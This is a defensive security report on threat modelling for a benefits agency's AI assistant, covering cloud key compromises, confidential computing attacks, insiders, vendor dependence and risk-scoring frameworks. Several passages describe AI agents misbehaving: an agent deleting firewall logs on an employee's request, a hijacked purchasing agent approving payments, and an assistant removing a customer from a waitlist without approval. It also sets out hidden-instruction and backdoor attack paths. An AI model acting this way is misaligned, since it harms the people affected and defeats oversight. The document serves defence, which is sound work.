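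Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021, but its systems still accepted it. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the checks allowed the group to use it to sign tokens for government and business mailboxes. Neither the Board nor Microsoft could establish how the group got the key. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture.

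The State Department discovered the break-in because it had paid for more detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual access to mail. Customers without those logs had little chance of detecting the break-in. If the benefits office's assistant had accepted tokens signed with such a key, the intruders could have posed as any caseworker, and the assistant's access controls would have treated them as legitimate users.

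Microsoft has since reported that it keeps the signing keys for its main login services in dedicated security hardware and replaces them automatically. It has also moved the consumer signing service into confidential virtual machines and given customers more of the detailed logs at no extra charge. These changes address the specific failures well, but the evidence for them comes mostly from Microsoft. The Board can no longer check them independently, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

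A flaw disclosed in September 2025 suggests that the underlying danger remains. Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found that Microsoft's login service accepted certain internal tokens without properly checking which customer they came from. With a token from his own test account, he could have become an administrator of almost any other organisation that used the service. He thought separate national clouds were probably not affected. Microsoft fixed the main flaw within days of his report in July and said it had found no sign of abuse. The two cases justify giving a failure of the provider's login system its own row in the threat model, even if the agency can do little more than keep independent logs and encrypt its most sensitive files with keys held elsewhere.

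### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing is meant to protect data from whoever controls the rest of the server, including an intruder in the control plane. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the software managing the server cannot read it. NVIDIA extended this to GPUs with the H100, which encrypts traffic between the protected virtual machine and the GPU and blocks the rest of the server from the GPU's memory. The H100 does not encrypt data in its own memory, so protection there depends on the chip's access controls.

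Remote attestation lets the agency check that it is sending data to such a machine and not to an ordinary one. The agency's key server sends a random number it has never used before, and the processor and GPU each sign that number along with a measurement of the software and firmware they started with. If everything matches, the server releases the key that decrypts the office's adapter.

The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report. The key server has to be outside the provider's control, because a provider that could change the server's rules could approve any machine.

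This would have helped against an intruder who gained control of the cluster, as in the SAP case, because administrative rights would not reveal the adapter in the protected machine's memory. It would not have stopped Storm-0558, because a protected application still responds to anyone with a valid login token. Such an application can also leak data through careless logging.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that physical access can defeat the protection. Their attack, TEE.fail, used a device built for under $1,000 that sits between a server's memory module and its main board and records the encrypted traffic. It worked on current server processors from Intel and AMD with DDR5 memory. The encryption on these processors is deterministic, which means that

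same data + same address = same encrypted value

An observer can therefore see when a value recurs without being able to read it. The researchers watched these repetitions during cryptographic calculations and recovered secret keys, including keys that sign attestation reports. With the signing keys, they could forge a report from a machine that had no protection. The same weakness let them undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection, because a customer relies on the processor's report as well as the GPU's.

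The attacker needs administrative control of the server and physical access to its hardware, so an ordinary tenant cannot carry out this attack over the network. The people best placed to do so are the provider's employees or a state that can enter the building. Intel and AMD treat such physical attacks as outside what their products are designed to stop. Their position is consistent, but it leaves a gap in protection for customers who bought the technology to avoid having to trust the data centre.

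An attacker could also buy a genuine processor, extract its key in a private laboratory and use it to forge reports for an unprotected machine elsewhere. The signatures would be valid, so the benefits office's key server might release the adapter. To prevent this, the office can accept reports only from processors and GPUs on a list of those installed in its government region. The provider must supply that list and keep it accurate, so the office still depends on the provider's records and on the locks and guards around the machines.

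## Insiders: agency staff, cloud operators, vendors and AI agents

Some people still have legitimate access to an agency's AI system even when it uses encrypted memory and signed hardware reports. Caseworkers need to open files, data scientists need to run training jobs, and engineers at the cloud provider and the model vendor need to fix faults. They all start inside a trust boundary, as does any software that acts with their permissions.

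### Four kinds of insider

A malicious insider intends harm, like a caseworker who sells medical records. A coerced insider acts unwillingly because of pressure such as a debt, a threat to a relative or a law that obliges him to help an intelligence service. A careless insider means well but takes risks, such as copying fine-tuning examples to her laptop to work at home. An impersonated insider takes no part in the attack, which an outsider carries out using her account.

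All four look alike to the software, because each appears as a valid user making a permitted request, but they need different safeguards. Login keys that cannot be copied prevent most impersonation but do not stop their rightful owners from misusing access. Training helps careless staff but also teaches malicious staff what the security team looks for. A background check at hiring may find an existing debt, but not one that an employee runs up five years later.

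### What ordinary permissions expose

The table shows what people can reach in the benefits office's system without breaking in or exceeding their access rights. It assumes that the office fine-tunes some models itself and also calls a hosted model.

| Role | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Her claimants' files and their summaries | Corrections that enter the next training set |
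| Data scientist | Pooled training examples, checkpoints, adapters, sometimes the test letters | Training data, settings, the model submitted for approval |
| Agency's cloud administrator | Any storage folder he can grant himself access to, often including logs | Permissions, logging settings, running machines |
| Cloud provider's engineer | Disks and memory of machines under repair, unless encryption prevents it | Firmware, the control plane, the software that separates tenants |
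| Model vendor's engineer | Prompts and answers kept for abuse checks; the closed weights | Model versions, filters, refusals |

The data scientist's access is easy to underestimate from her job title, because the pooled training folder may hold letters from every caseload in the office. Someone stealing medical records would gain far more from her account than from a caseworker's.

### Why access control leaves a gap

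MITRE's SAFE-AI framework lists the controls that apply to each threat and the risk that remains afterwards. Under at least five threats, including loss of a model and unauthorized access to data, Kressel and colleagues give the same warning: "Risks from insider threats are not addressed by mitigations focused on access control." A data scientist with permission to download the adapter will pass the access check whether she plans to debug it or sell it, and the log entry will be the same in both cases.

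The framework's entry on insiders recommends separation of duties (AC-5) and least privilege (AC-6) for the infrastructure and software around a model. For models and data, it lists an insider threat programme (PM-12), protection of stored data (SC-28), monitoring (SI-4) and tainting (SI-20). Tainting means planting marked data that reveals a leak if it turns up elsewhere. Kressel and colleagues say these controls cannot eliminate the risk, even together.

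AI may make the problem worse because models can need frequent corrective maintenance as the data they receive changes, and AI teams tend to use fewer process controls than ordinary software teams. Each time a model is retrained, someone has another legitimate reason to handle the letters and the weights.

### What each safeguard misses

Separation of duties, which the office already needs for its evaluations, makes sabotage harder because sabotage usually takes several steps. It does not stop a malicious caseworker from selling files in her own caseload, because her job lets her read them without anyone else's involvement.

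Two-person approval requires a colleague to agree before, say, anyone copies an adapter out of the registry. An impersonator with one stolen account cannot get past it alone. Its value depends on how well the second person understands the request. If reviewers recognise a harmful request with probability *q*, then

share of harmful requests that pass = 1 − q

If a reviewer approves forty requests in a morning with little checking, *q* falls close to zero, although the records will still list two approvers for every request.

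Under temporary access, an administrator has no standing rights. He requests rights for each job, and they expire when the job should be finished. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include temporary access in the third of RAND's five levels for protecting know-how. An administrator who does twenty two-hour jobs a year has active rights for 40 of 8,760 hours, or about 0.5% of the time, so a stolen password will usually give access to very little. Temporary access hinders a malicious administrator much less, because he can wait for a genuine repair and copy the files during it.

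Customer-held keys keep the decryption of stored files outside the provider's control. A provider's engineer who copies a disk gets only encrypted data, and the agency can cut off access by withdrawing the key. The key does not restrict the agency's own data scientist, who uses it every time she opens a file. The provider's engineer may also be able to read data once a server has decrypted it in memory, unless the agency uses confidential computing.

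Independent logging sends records to a system that the people being logged cannot edit. This prevents an administrator from deleting evidence of his actions and lets investigators work out how a careless export happened. But logging does not stop a coerced employee who fears the person threatening him more than discovery. At the fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add mandatory holidays and job rotation, since some schemes are discovered only when the person hiding them is away.

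### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China and other countries to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified information. Rules on who could handle that data barred the foreign engineers from working on the systems directly, so Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances. An engineer abroad described a repair or supplied the commands, and an escort entered the commands into the government system.

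The escort arrangement was a form of two-person control, but many escorts had much less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. Some were former soldiers with little programming experience. A former Microsoft engineer told ProPublica that an escort would not know if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. ProPublica did not establish that any engineer had misused the arrangement. Part of the concern was coercion, because Chinese law can require people to help the state's intelligence services.

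Microsoft replied that its staff and contractors followed US government requirements, that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that escorts received training. It also said it had described the arrangement to the government during authorization. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department in 2025. The plan mentioned escorted access but not that the engineers were foreign, so an authorizing official who read it could have approved the arrangement without knowing about that risk.

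Three days after the first report, Microsoft said it had stopped using teams in China to support the department's cloud. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, ordered an outside audit at the company's expense and opened a separate investigation. In September, the department changed its rules for cloud providers. Providers may no longer use personnel from adversarial countries, must keep detailed records of foreign engineers' work, and must use escorts with enough technical knowledge to supervise that work. In December, Congress passed a law banning access from China and other adversarial countries.

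The requirement for skilled escorts does more to repair the control than the ban, which received most of the attention. An engineer in a friendly country can also be malicious, or an outsider can be using his account, and an escort who cannot read a script protects against neither. Other agencies should ask their providers who performs remote maintenance, from where, and whether the supervisor could recognise a harmful command.

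### Know-how that nobody can lock in one place

These safeguards protect files much better than they protect what people know. RAND's 2026 study concerns algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some take only a few sentences to explain. They are worth stealing because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief with the computers and staff to use a stolen technique can improve every model they train afterwards, whereas a stolen weights file gives them one working model.

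Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's earlier catalogue of attack vectors for model weights, using published espionage cases, a workshop, interviews and their own experience. They tested each candidate vector against criteria including feasibility and whether it needed its own defence. Six of the resulting 44 vectors were new, including former employees, shoulder surfing and elicitation (drawing information out of someone in conversation). The twenty experts rated both attacks and defences, and the researchers compared the ratings to find defences that were too weak or stronger than necessary.

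The experts rated human channels as highly feasible for every attacker from OC1 to OC5, and those at the workshop consistently ranked them first among the threats. RAND's 2024 table gave amateurs the lowest score for bribery, but many human channels need no bribe, which probably explains the difference. For example, an employee may give an idea away in a conference talk or while complaining about work to a friend. Like the 2024 scores, the ratings are expert judgement, so they are better evidence of which channels to examine than of how often those channels fail.

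RAND's main remedy is compartmentalization, which divides knowledge into parts and limits who knows each one. Suppose 200 people know a complete method, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking it. Then

P(the whole method leaks) = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If the organisation divides the method into five parts and gives each part to a different 40 people, the chance that something leaks is still 87%. The chance that all five parts leak in the same year is

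(1 − 0.99⁴⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.4%

The approach suits knowledge that spreads through code, documents and memory because it does not depend on finding every copy and it limits what any one person, including a planted spy, can give away. The calculation assumes that a thief needs all five parts and that nobody knows more than one. The second condition is hard to meet in AI research because people often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

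The burden on staff grows with each level. At the second level, teams avoid sharing sensitive work with people who don't need it. The third adds formal lists of who may enter each compartment, and the fourth separates compartments by encryption. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments. Staff may work on the protected insights only at approved sites, and they face travel restrictions. RAND also lists on-site living quarters. The experts agreed that compartments were necessary, but disagreed about whether the higher levels were worth the lost productivity and collaboration.

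The benefits office has little knowledge of this kind. It might have a rule for choosing which claims to check for fraud, and a small team can keep that rule to itself with almost no difficulty. Deciding how widely to share such knowledge is harder for a defence laboratory that designs its own training methods.

### When the vendor changes, restricts or withdraws the model

A model vendor can disrupt an agency without breaking any rules. It can replace a hosted model with a version that writes worse summaries, add a filter that blocks discussion of certain injuries, or retire the model. A threat model should list dependence on the vendor separately from the risk of a rogue vendor employee, because these changes may be management decisions, which staff vetting would not prevent.

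A dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concerned this power. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account, in its court petition, of how the dispute began. The department started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September, it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The designation stopped defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology in their work for the department.

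The department argues that a company able to build restrictions into a model could block military work that the department considers lawful and necessary. Anthropic answers that the law is aimed at hostile foreign actors, and that the department was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

Courts have split over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation, finding no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law depends on what it does, not why, according to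 ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse judged from three earlier cases that the full court would probably rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). At that point, the upheld designation still applied to Defense Department work, but the September ruling did not bar other federal agencies from using Anthropic's products.

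An agency can plan for this dependency without deciding who is right. It can find a disclosed restriction before signing a contract by testing whether the model refuses any of the tasks it needs done. Later, unannounced changes are harder to find, so the agency should ask for a fixed model version, advance notice of any replacement and time to repeat its tests. A good relationship with the vendor does not guarantee supply either. In the Pentagon's case, the customer's own leadership ordered the withdrawal.

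The likely interruption is easy to estimate:

days without a model = max(0, days needed to replace it − days of notice)

If the benefits office needs 90 days to test and approve a substitute model and its contract gives 30 days' notice, caseworkers will have to write their own summaries for 60 days. Keeping a second model tested and approved would shorten this gap. An open-weight model is a particularly useful reserve because its developer cannot withdraw a copy the office already holds, although the office would need GPUs to run it.

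### AI agents with delegated credentials

An AI agent should count as an insider if it holds credentials and chooses its own steps. An ordinary program with the same credentials carries out only the steps its developers wrote, which an analyst can read in advance. An agent chooses its steps while it runs, and text from outsiders can influence its choices. The analyst therefore has to assume, as with an employee, that the agent might do anything its permissions allow.

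By this test, the office's summarising assistant is not an insider, because the application fetches the passages and the model only writes text. The claimants' version, which can look up a claim and message staff, is an insider with very little reach. An agent that can search case files and change payment records needs its own row in the threat model.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) similarly warns that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat while the agent appears to work normally. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In one of its scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent that has broad access to email, contracts and payments. The attacker inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The logs look legitimate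 because a trusted agent took every action.

This is an example of a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that somebody with low privileges manipulates. The usual remedy is to limit the agent to rights that both the user and the task require:

agent's rights = user's rights ∩ rights needed for the task

An agent working on one claim therefore has access to one file, as the assistant's search does. If the office gives it a shared account that can open all 60,000 files, a caseworker could ask it for any of them, and an instruction hidden in a letter could make it expose them. The system also has to check these rights at each request, because the guidance warns that an attacker can exploit a permission checked only at start-up.

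The guidance recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, listed in a registry, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. Agents should not be able to raise their own privileges, and any rights they delegate to other agents should expire. Agents should also have no write access to logs. In another scenario, a malicious employee asks an agent that installs security patches to "clean up" the firewall logs as well, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it.

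Some safeguards for human insiders work less well on agents. The guidance suggests that several agents approve actions of moderate risk, and that a person joins them when the stakes are high. Two agents that run the same model may both follow an instruction in a claimant's letter, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people. The threat of dismissal or prosecution does not deter agents, and they can act faster than anyone can read the log. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face incident.

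An agent can also cause harm without being attacked. In August, an Australian Signals Directorate notice discussed news reports that an AI assistant had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. An agent that behaved this way with permission to reorder a queue of benefit appeals could delay somebody's income.

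The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out an agent that handles medical evidence, however narrow its permissions. An office that deployed one would depart from the joint advice of six cybersecurity agencies, and its authorizing official should explicitly approve that decision. The office could start more cautiously with an agent that books appointments or orders supplies, using an account that cannot open the case files.

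## Building the threat model and choosing controls

The benefits office can now combine these attacks in one threat model. The case and its scores are invented but based on real attack results.

The office takes a vendor's closed model from its cloud provider's catalogue and fine-tunes it on 5,000 past medical letters that a contractor has labelled. The provider runs the resulting adapter with the vendor's weights, on machines that also serve other tenants. The assistant writes 2,000 summaries a day. It searches only the caseworker's open file and shows her plain text. The office keeps the full text of every exchange for 30 months.

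### Assets, boundaries and four attack paths

| Trust boundary | What crosses it | Assets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public to agency | Claimants' letters | Search index, accuracy of summaries |
| Contractor to agency | Labels for past letters | Fine-tuning examples |
| Vendor to provider's platform | New versions of the model | Accuracy of every summary |
| Agency to provider | Training jobs, adapter, prompts | Adapter, prompts |
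| Tenant to tenant | Nothing, if the provider's separation works | Adapter and prompts in memory |
| Administrators to stored data | Logins, changes of permission | Fine-tuning examples, adapter, evaluation artifacts, inference log |

The data-flow diagram has no arrows between tenants because no data should pass between them. An analyst who looked for threats only along the arrows would miss threats between tenants, so the office also draws the machine they share.

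The analyst then writes one attack path for each class of adversary.

| Path | Adversary | Phase of entry | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile letter | External: a dishonest claimant | Data | He hides an instruction in a letter. The assistant retrieves it and reports that his evidence is complete, and the caseworker accepts the summary. |
| Backdoored model | Supply-chain: a criminal group | Model | The group breaks into the vendor and poisons its training data. The office fine-tunes the published model, and accomplices submit letters containing the trigger. |
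| Stolen login | Insider: a criminal impersonating an administrator | Inference | He tricks the administrator into revealing her login, gives her account access to the inference log and downloads it. |
| Hostile neighbour | Cross-tenant: a criminal group renting capacity | Inference | The group escapes from its container through a flaw the provider has not patched, then reads the memory of the shared machine. |

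The evidence for these paths varies in strength. Wang and colleagues measured how often hidden instructions work, though mostly on agents that take actions. RAND's experts gave the top score for criminal groups to deceiving staff. Wiz demonstrated the container escape. There are laboratory results for the backdoored model, but no confirmed case of criminals using one.

### Scoring the paths

The office scores feasibility and impact from 1 to 5. Feasibility is 5 if the attacker can try the attack immediately with what he already has, 3 if it depends on one mistake by somebody else, and 1 if it needs access or skill he almost certainly lacks. Impact is 1 for a nuisance and 2 for harm to one claimant. For harm to many claimants, it is 3 if the attack affects up to three months of cases, 4 if it affects up to a year, and 5 if it affects more than a year.

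priority = feasibility × impact

The table gives the illustrative scores, first for the system as it stands and then with one change at a time. Ranks are in brackets.

| Path | As it stands | Dedicated host | State attacker | Log text kept for 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | 3 × 5 = 15 (1) | 15 (1) | 4 × 5 = 20 (1) | 3 × 3 = 9 (2=) |
| Hostile letter | 5 × 2 = 10 (2) | 10 (2) | 10 (4) | 10 (1) |
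| Hostile neighbour | 3 × 3 = 9 (3) | 1 × 3 = 3 (4) | 4 × 3 = 12 (3) | 9 (2=) |
| Backdoored model | 2 × 4 = 8 (4) | 8 (3) | 4 × 4 = 16 (2) | 8 (4) |

A dedicated host moves the hostile neighbour from third to last among the risks. But an office that paid for dedicated machines first would not have reduced its largest risk, the stolen login.

Replacing the criminals with an ordinary operation by a foreign intelligence service (OC4 on RAND's scale) raises the feasibility of three paths. The letter's feasibility stays the same because any claimant can already send one, so it drops to last place. The table holds impact constant to isolate the effect of capability. In practice, the office would also rescore impact, because an intelligence service is likely to want particular people's records and to have little interest in a false payment.

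Keeping the text for 60 days instead of 30 months cuts the log an attacker could steal from about 1.8 million exchanges to 120,000. This lowers the login path's score from 15 to 9. The letter path then ranks first, but its one-point lead is too small to matter on scales this coarse. Shorter retention may also cost far less than dedicated machines, although investigators would lose the older prompts.

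Multiplying the scores gives 10 for both a path that leads to frequent small fraud (likelihood 5, impact 2) and one that leads to a rare disaster (likelihood 2, impact 5). The authorizing official should therefore see both scores as well as the product.

### Why multiplying step probabilities misleads

Some analysts try to be more precise by giving each step a probability and multiplying. Suppose an outsider has to steal the administrator's login, open the log, open the training folder and download the adapter. The analyst considers each step separately and gives each a 30% chance:

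0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.8%

This would be correct if the steps were independent. But the last three are hard only for someone without the login. The correct calculation uses the chance of each step *given* that the earlier ones have succeeded:

P(all four) = P(login) × P(log | login) × P(folder | login, log) × P(adapter | login, log, folder)

If the login makes each later step 90% likely, the combined probability is 0.3 × 0.9³, or about 22%, so the simple product was too low by a factor of 27.

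The same mistake can also make the risk look too high. Suppose the analyst lists the theft of the log, the folder and the adapter as three separate paths, each with a probability of 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. Treating them as independent gives a 61% chance of at least one theft (1 − 0.73³). The true figure cannot exceed 30%, because all three depend on the same stolen login.

The office should therefore draw the login as a single point on the diagram and list everything it gives access to. It could also use separate logins for the log and the training folder, so that a thief would have to steal two logins to get both. The benefit largely disappears if one administrator keeps both logins on the same laptop.

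### Mapping two paths to controls

In MITRE's SAFE-AI framework, Kressel and colleagues connect threats to the controls in NIST Special Publication 800-53. The framework changes three of the seven steps in NIST's Risk Management Framework (Prepare, Select and Assess). They divide a system into four elements: the environment (infrastructure and networks), the AI platform (software), the AI model and the AI data. For each of 40 threats, they describe the concern, list controls under the elements where they apply and state the remaining risk. They also supply interview questions for assessors.

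Across all the threats, they identify 100 controls that AI may affect. Fifteen of these are not in NIST's low, moderate or high baselines, including tainting (SI-20), data sanitization (AC-4(25)) and customer-controlled encryption keys (SA-9(6)). Even an office that starts from the high baseline has to add these itself.

Kressel and colleagues point out that controls on an AI service are usually hybrid, meaning the customer carries out part of each control and inherits the rest from the service's operator. The office should therefore assign each task within a control to one party and never mark a task "shared".

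For the hostile letter, SAFE-AI's entry on indirect prompt injection lists six controls, all under the AI platform.

| Control | Task in this case | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Limit each search to the open file | Agency |
| SI-10, input validation | Remove hidden text at intake and mark outside text in the prompt | Agency |
| SI-3, malicious code protection | Run a detector for injected instructions | Vendor |
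| SI-4, system monitoring | Raise an alert when a summary announces a decision | Agency |
| AU-6, review of audit records | Check which letters the assistant retrieved before an odd summary | Agency |
| CM-5, restrictions on changes | Limit who can edit the standing instructions | Agency |
| CM-5, restrictions on changes | Announce new model versions before they take effect | Vendor |

The list omits controls on outgoing data. Reddy and Gujral matched the outgoing link in EchoLeak to AC-4 and SC-7, so the office adds both and takes responsibility for keeping links and images out of summaries. The letter's impact is only 2 because of this control and the search limit. If the assistant could search every file and load outside images, the office would have to score the impact much higher.

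After these measures, the office might lower the letter's feasibility from 5 to 4, giving a priority of 8. Its entry for residual risk could read: "A reworded instruction may still slant a summary, and a busy caseworker may accept it." Kressel and colleagues likewise warn that controls have limited effect when hostile text can come from any uncontrolled source. In their entry on altered documents, they suggest that people spot-check the results, which the office could do by comparing a sample of summaries with the original letters.

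For the stolen login, the office uses SAFE-AI's entry on insider threats, which lists controls under all four elements. The table gives the main ones.

| Element | Control | Task in this case | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | IA-2, user authentication | Issue login keys that a thief cannot copy | Agency |
| Environment | AC-6, least privilege | Grant administrators rights for each job and let them expire | Agency |
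| Environment | SI-4, system monitoring | Record every read of the log | Provider |
| Environment | SI-4, system monitoring | Investigate bulk downloads | Agency |
| Environment | MA-5, maintenance personnel | Supervise engineers who repair the machines | Provider |
| Environment | PM-12, insider threat programme | Cover staff who can read prompts kept for abuse checks | Vendor |
| AI platform | AC-5, separation of duties | Have different people run the model registry and the log | Agency |
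| AI model | SC-28, protection of stored data | Encrypt the adapter | Provider |
| AI model | SC-28, protection of stored data | Hold the encryption key | Agency |
| AI data | SI-20, tainting | Plant invented claimants among the training letters | Agency |

With these controls and 60-day retention, the office might score this path 2 × 3 = 6. A coerced administrator, or a thief who takes over her logged-in session, could still copy up to 60 days of prompts. The authorizing official either accepts this residual risk in writing or asks for a shorter retention period.

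Shorter retention reduced this path more than any other measure in the scoring table, but it is not among SAFE-AI's 100 controls. The office has to address retention anyway, because the NIST catalogue covers it in AU-11 and SI-12, which are in all three baselines. However, an assessor who concentrated on the 100 would have no particular reason to ask whether keeping prompts for 30 months is too long.

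SAFE-AI has other gaps in this case. None of its 40 threats is an attack by a neighbouring tenant, although several list SC-4, the control on information left in shared resources. For model poisoning, it lists only one control, SR-3, though the accompanying text also recommends access limits and continual testing. An assessor working on the backdoored model also has to read the separate entries on backdoors and on suppliers' models. SAFE-AI is therefore more useful for checking the office's own attack paths than for replacing them.

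### Other ways to set priorities

RAND's guidance on the AI lifecycle starts from the controls. RAND took threats from two published lists, one by OWASP and one by BIML, a research institute for machine-learning security. It used a weighted sum of the threats to estimate which controls could reduce risk the most, then listed them in that order. In general form, such a score is

score of a control = Σ (weight of each threat × how much the control helps against it)

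This order is quick to use and helps an agency that has no threat model yet. But a control that helps a little against many threats can rank above one that blocks a single serious attack path. For example, a separate cache for each tenant would probably score poorly even if one agency badly needed it. RAND offers the order as a starting point and says an organisation's own risks may differ.

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates most of the assessment. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire for one adversary at a time, such as a customer or an employee. The owner answers questions about how easily that adversary could carry out an attack, for example by changing the model's inputs, and how much harm would follow from a wrong answer, exposed training data or wasted computing power. FRAME converts these answers into numbers between 0 and 1. A language model rewords the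 questions to suit the system, so the owner needs technical knowledge of the system but no expertise in attacks on machine learning.

FRAME then combines the answers with a table that links each type of attack to what it requires and what it damages. It also looks up success rates from published experiments on similar systems and produces a ranked list.

Published success rates have an advantage over guesses, but they may be too high for the office, since Grosse and colleagues found that researchers tend to give attackers too much access. FRAME also covers only attacks on machine learning itself. The office would need to assess its highest-scoring path separately, because in that path a criminal tricks an administrator into revealing her password.

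*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), published in October, describes a method that does not estimate likelihood. The method is intended to lead two assessors who see the same evidence to the same result. An assessor inspects a specified item for each control, such as a list of software dependencies or a scan report, and scores the control from 0 to 3. Fixed rules based on one release of MITRE ATLAS turn these scores into a feasibility level from 0 to 3 for every attack technique. The level indicates whether the controls in place would allow the technique. Huang and colleagues state that it is not a probability or a forecast of attack frequency.

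They proved several properties of the calculation, including that strengthening a control never raises a technique's feasibility. They also tried the method on five open-source AI projects. When they set a chosen group of controls to the top score and recalculated, a summary index fell from 198 to 184 for KServe, a tool for running models, and from 324 to 266 for the Cassava Example project. The number of techniques at the lowest feasibility level rose from 2 to 9 for KServe and from 0 to 9 for the inference server vLLM. The index can improve even if the easiest attack remains just as feasible. In this test, the worst-rated technique did not improve because the controls that would have blocked it were outside the chosen group.

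| Method | What the office supplies | What it gets | Main gap in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | A list of threats and an assessor's judgement | Controls and residual risk for each threat | No entry for a hostile neighbour |
| RAND's ranking | Nothing, since the list is ready-made | Controls in order of possible benefit | Takes no account of the office's own paths |
| FRAME | Answers about the system and each adversary | A ranked list of attacks on machine learning | Omits the stolen login |
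| Huang and colleagues | Files, settings and scan reports | A feasibility level for each ATLAS technique | No cross-tenant attacker; the office cannot inspect the vendor's files |

Of these methods, the one by Huang and colleagues has the most candid explanation of what its scores mean, and the office should define its own scores the same way. A feasibility score of 3 should mean that the attack depends on one mistake by somebody else, and nobody should read it as a 60% chance. Scores defined this way don't show which of two equally feasible attacks to expect first, so the office still has to judge who would want to attack it.

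Huang and colleagues also rate each technique separately, so their results do not show that one stolen login lets an attacker use several techniques. Attack graphs, which map how one step makes others possible, can show this. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier method that uses attack graphs, but object that its weights are subjective.

### Evidence that any method finds real threats

There is very little evidence that any of these methods finds the threats that matter. The SAFE-AI paper describes a procedure but does not test it. RAND's ranking depends on how well the two lists and the weights reflect real attacks.

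Shapira and colleagues evaluated FRAME on six applications, including an email security system. They report exceptional accuracy and strong agreement with experts in attacks on machine learning. This is useful evidence that a system's owner could get similar advice without hiring a specialist. But the experts may overlook threats that are also missing from the research literature, and agreement with them does not show that attackers would choose the same targets.

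The evidence for Huang and colleagues' method concerns its consistency. In their main experiment, they assigned higher scores to some controls and confirmed that the results changed in response. They also made real improvements to copies of projects, such as adding a software bill of materials. Nobody attacked the projects in either exercise, so neither shows that a technique with a low feasibility level is hard to carry out.

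The small trial by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues came closer, because it checked three methods against an independent list of risks. It found large gaps in all three. A better test would give several teams a description of a system that researchers later broke into, such as SAP AI Core before Wiz examined it. The organisers would then count how many of the researchers' findings each team had predicted and how many false leads it had listed. Teams that remembered a published attack would spoil the result, so the cases would need to be recent or unpublished.

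The office can run a modest version itself by hiring testers who have not read its threat model. The measure is

recall = working attacks already in the threat model / all working attacks found

If the testers get eight attacks to work and the threat model includes five of them, recall is 63%. Eight attacks are too few for a precise estimate, but each of the three missing ones shows where the diagram or the list of adversaries was incomplete.

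A threat-modelling method can be worth using without this evidence, because a fixed procedure makes assessments comparable and leaves a record of why an official accepted a risk. An agency should choose a method for those reasons and should not cite its scores as proof that a system is safe.

### What is binding, draft or overdue

Several American documents could affect the office's choice of controls, but only some are in force. The table gives their status in early December 2026, assuming the office is a federal civilian agency.

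| Document | Status | Effect on the office |
|---|---|---|
| CISA directive BOD 26-04 | Binding; repair deadlines apply from 7 December 2026 | Must comply |
| FedRAMP's vulnerability rules | Mandatory for providers from 7 December 2026, with a grace period to 7 March 2027 | Its provider must comply |
| Most of FedRAMP's other Consolidated Rules | Mandatory from 1 January 2027, with later dates for some providers | Gets new kinds of evidence and notices from its provider |
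| NIST's control overlays for AI (COSIS) | Concept paper and one discussion draft | None yet |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Voluntary guidance |
| FY2026 defence act, sections 1512 and 1513 | Binding on the Defense Department; deadlines passed on 16 June 2026 | None |

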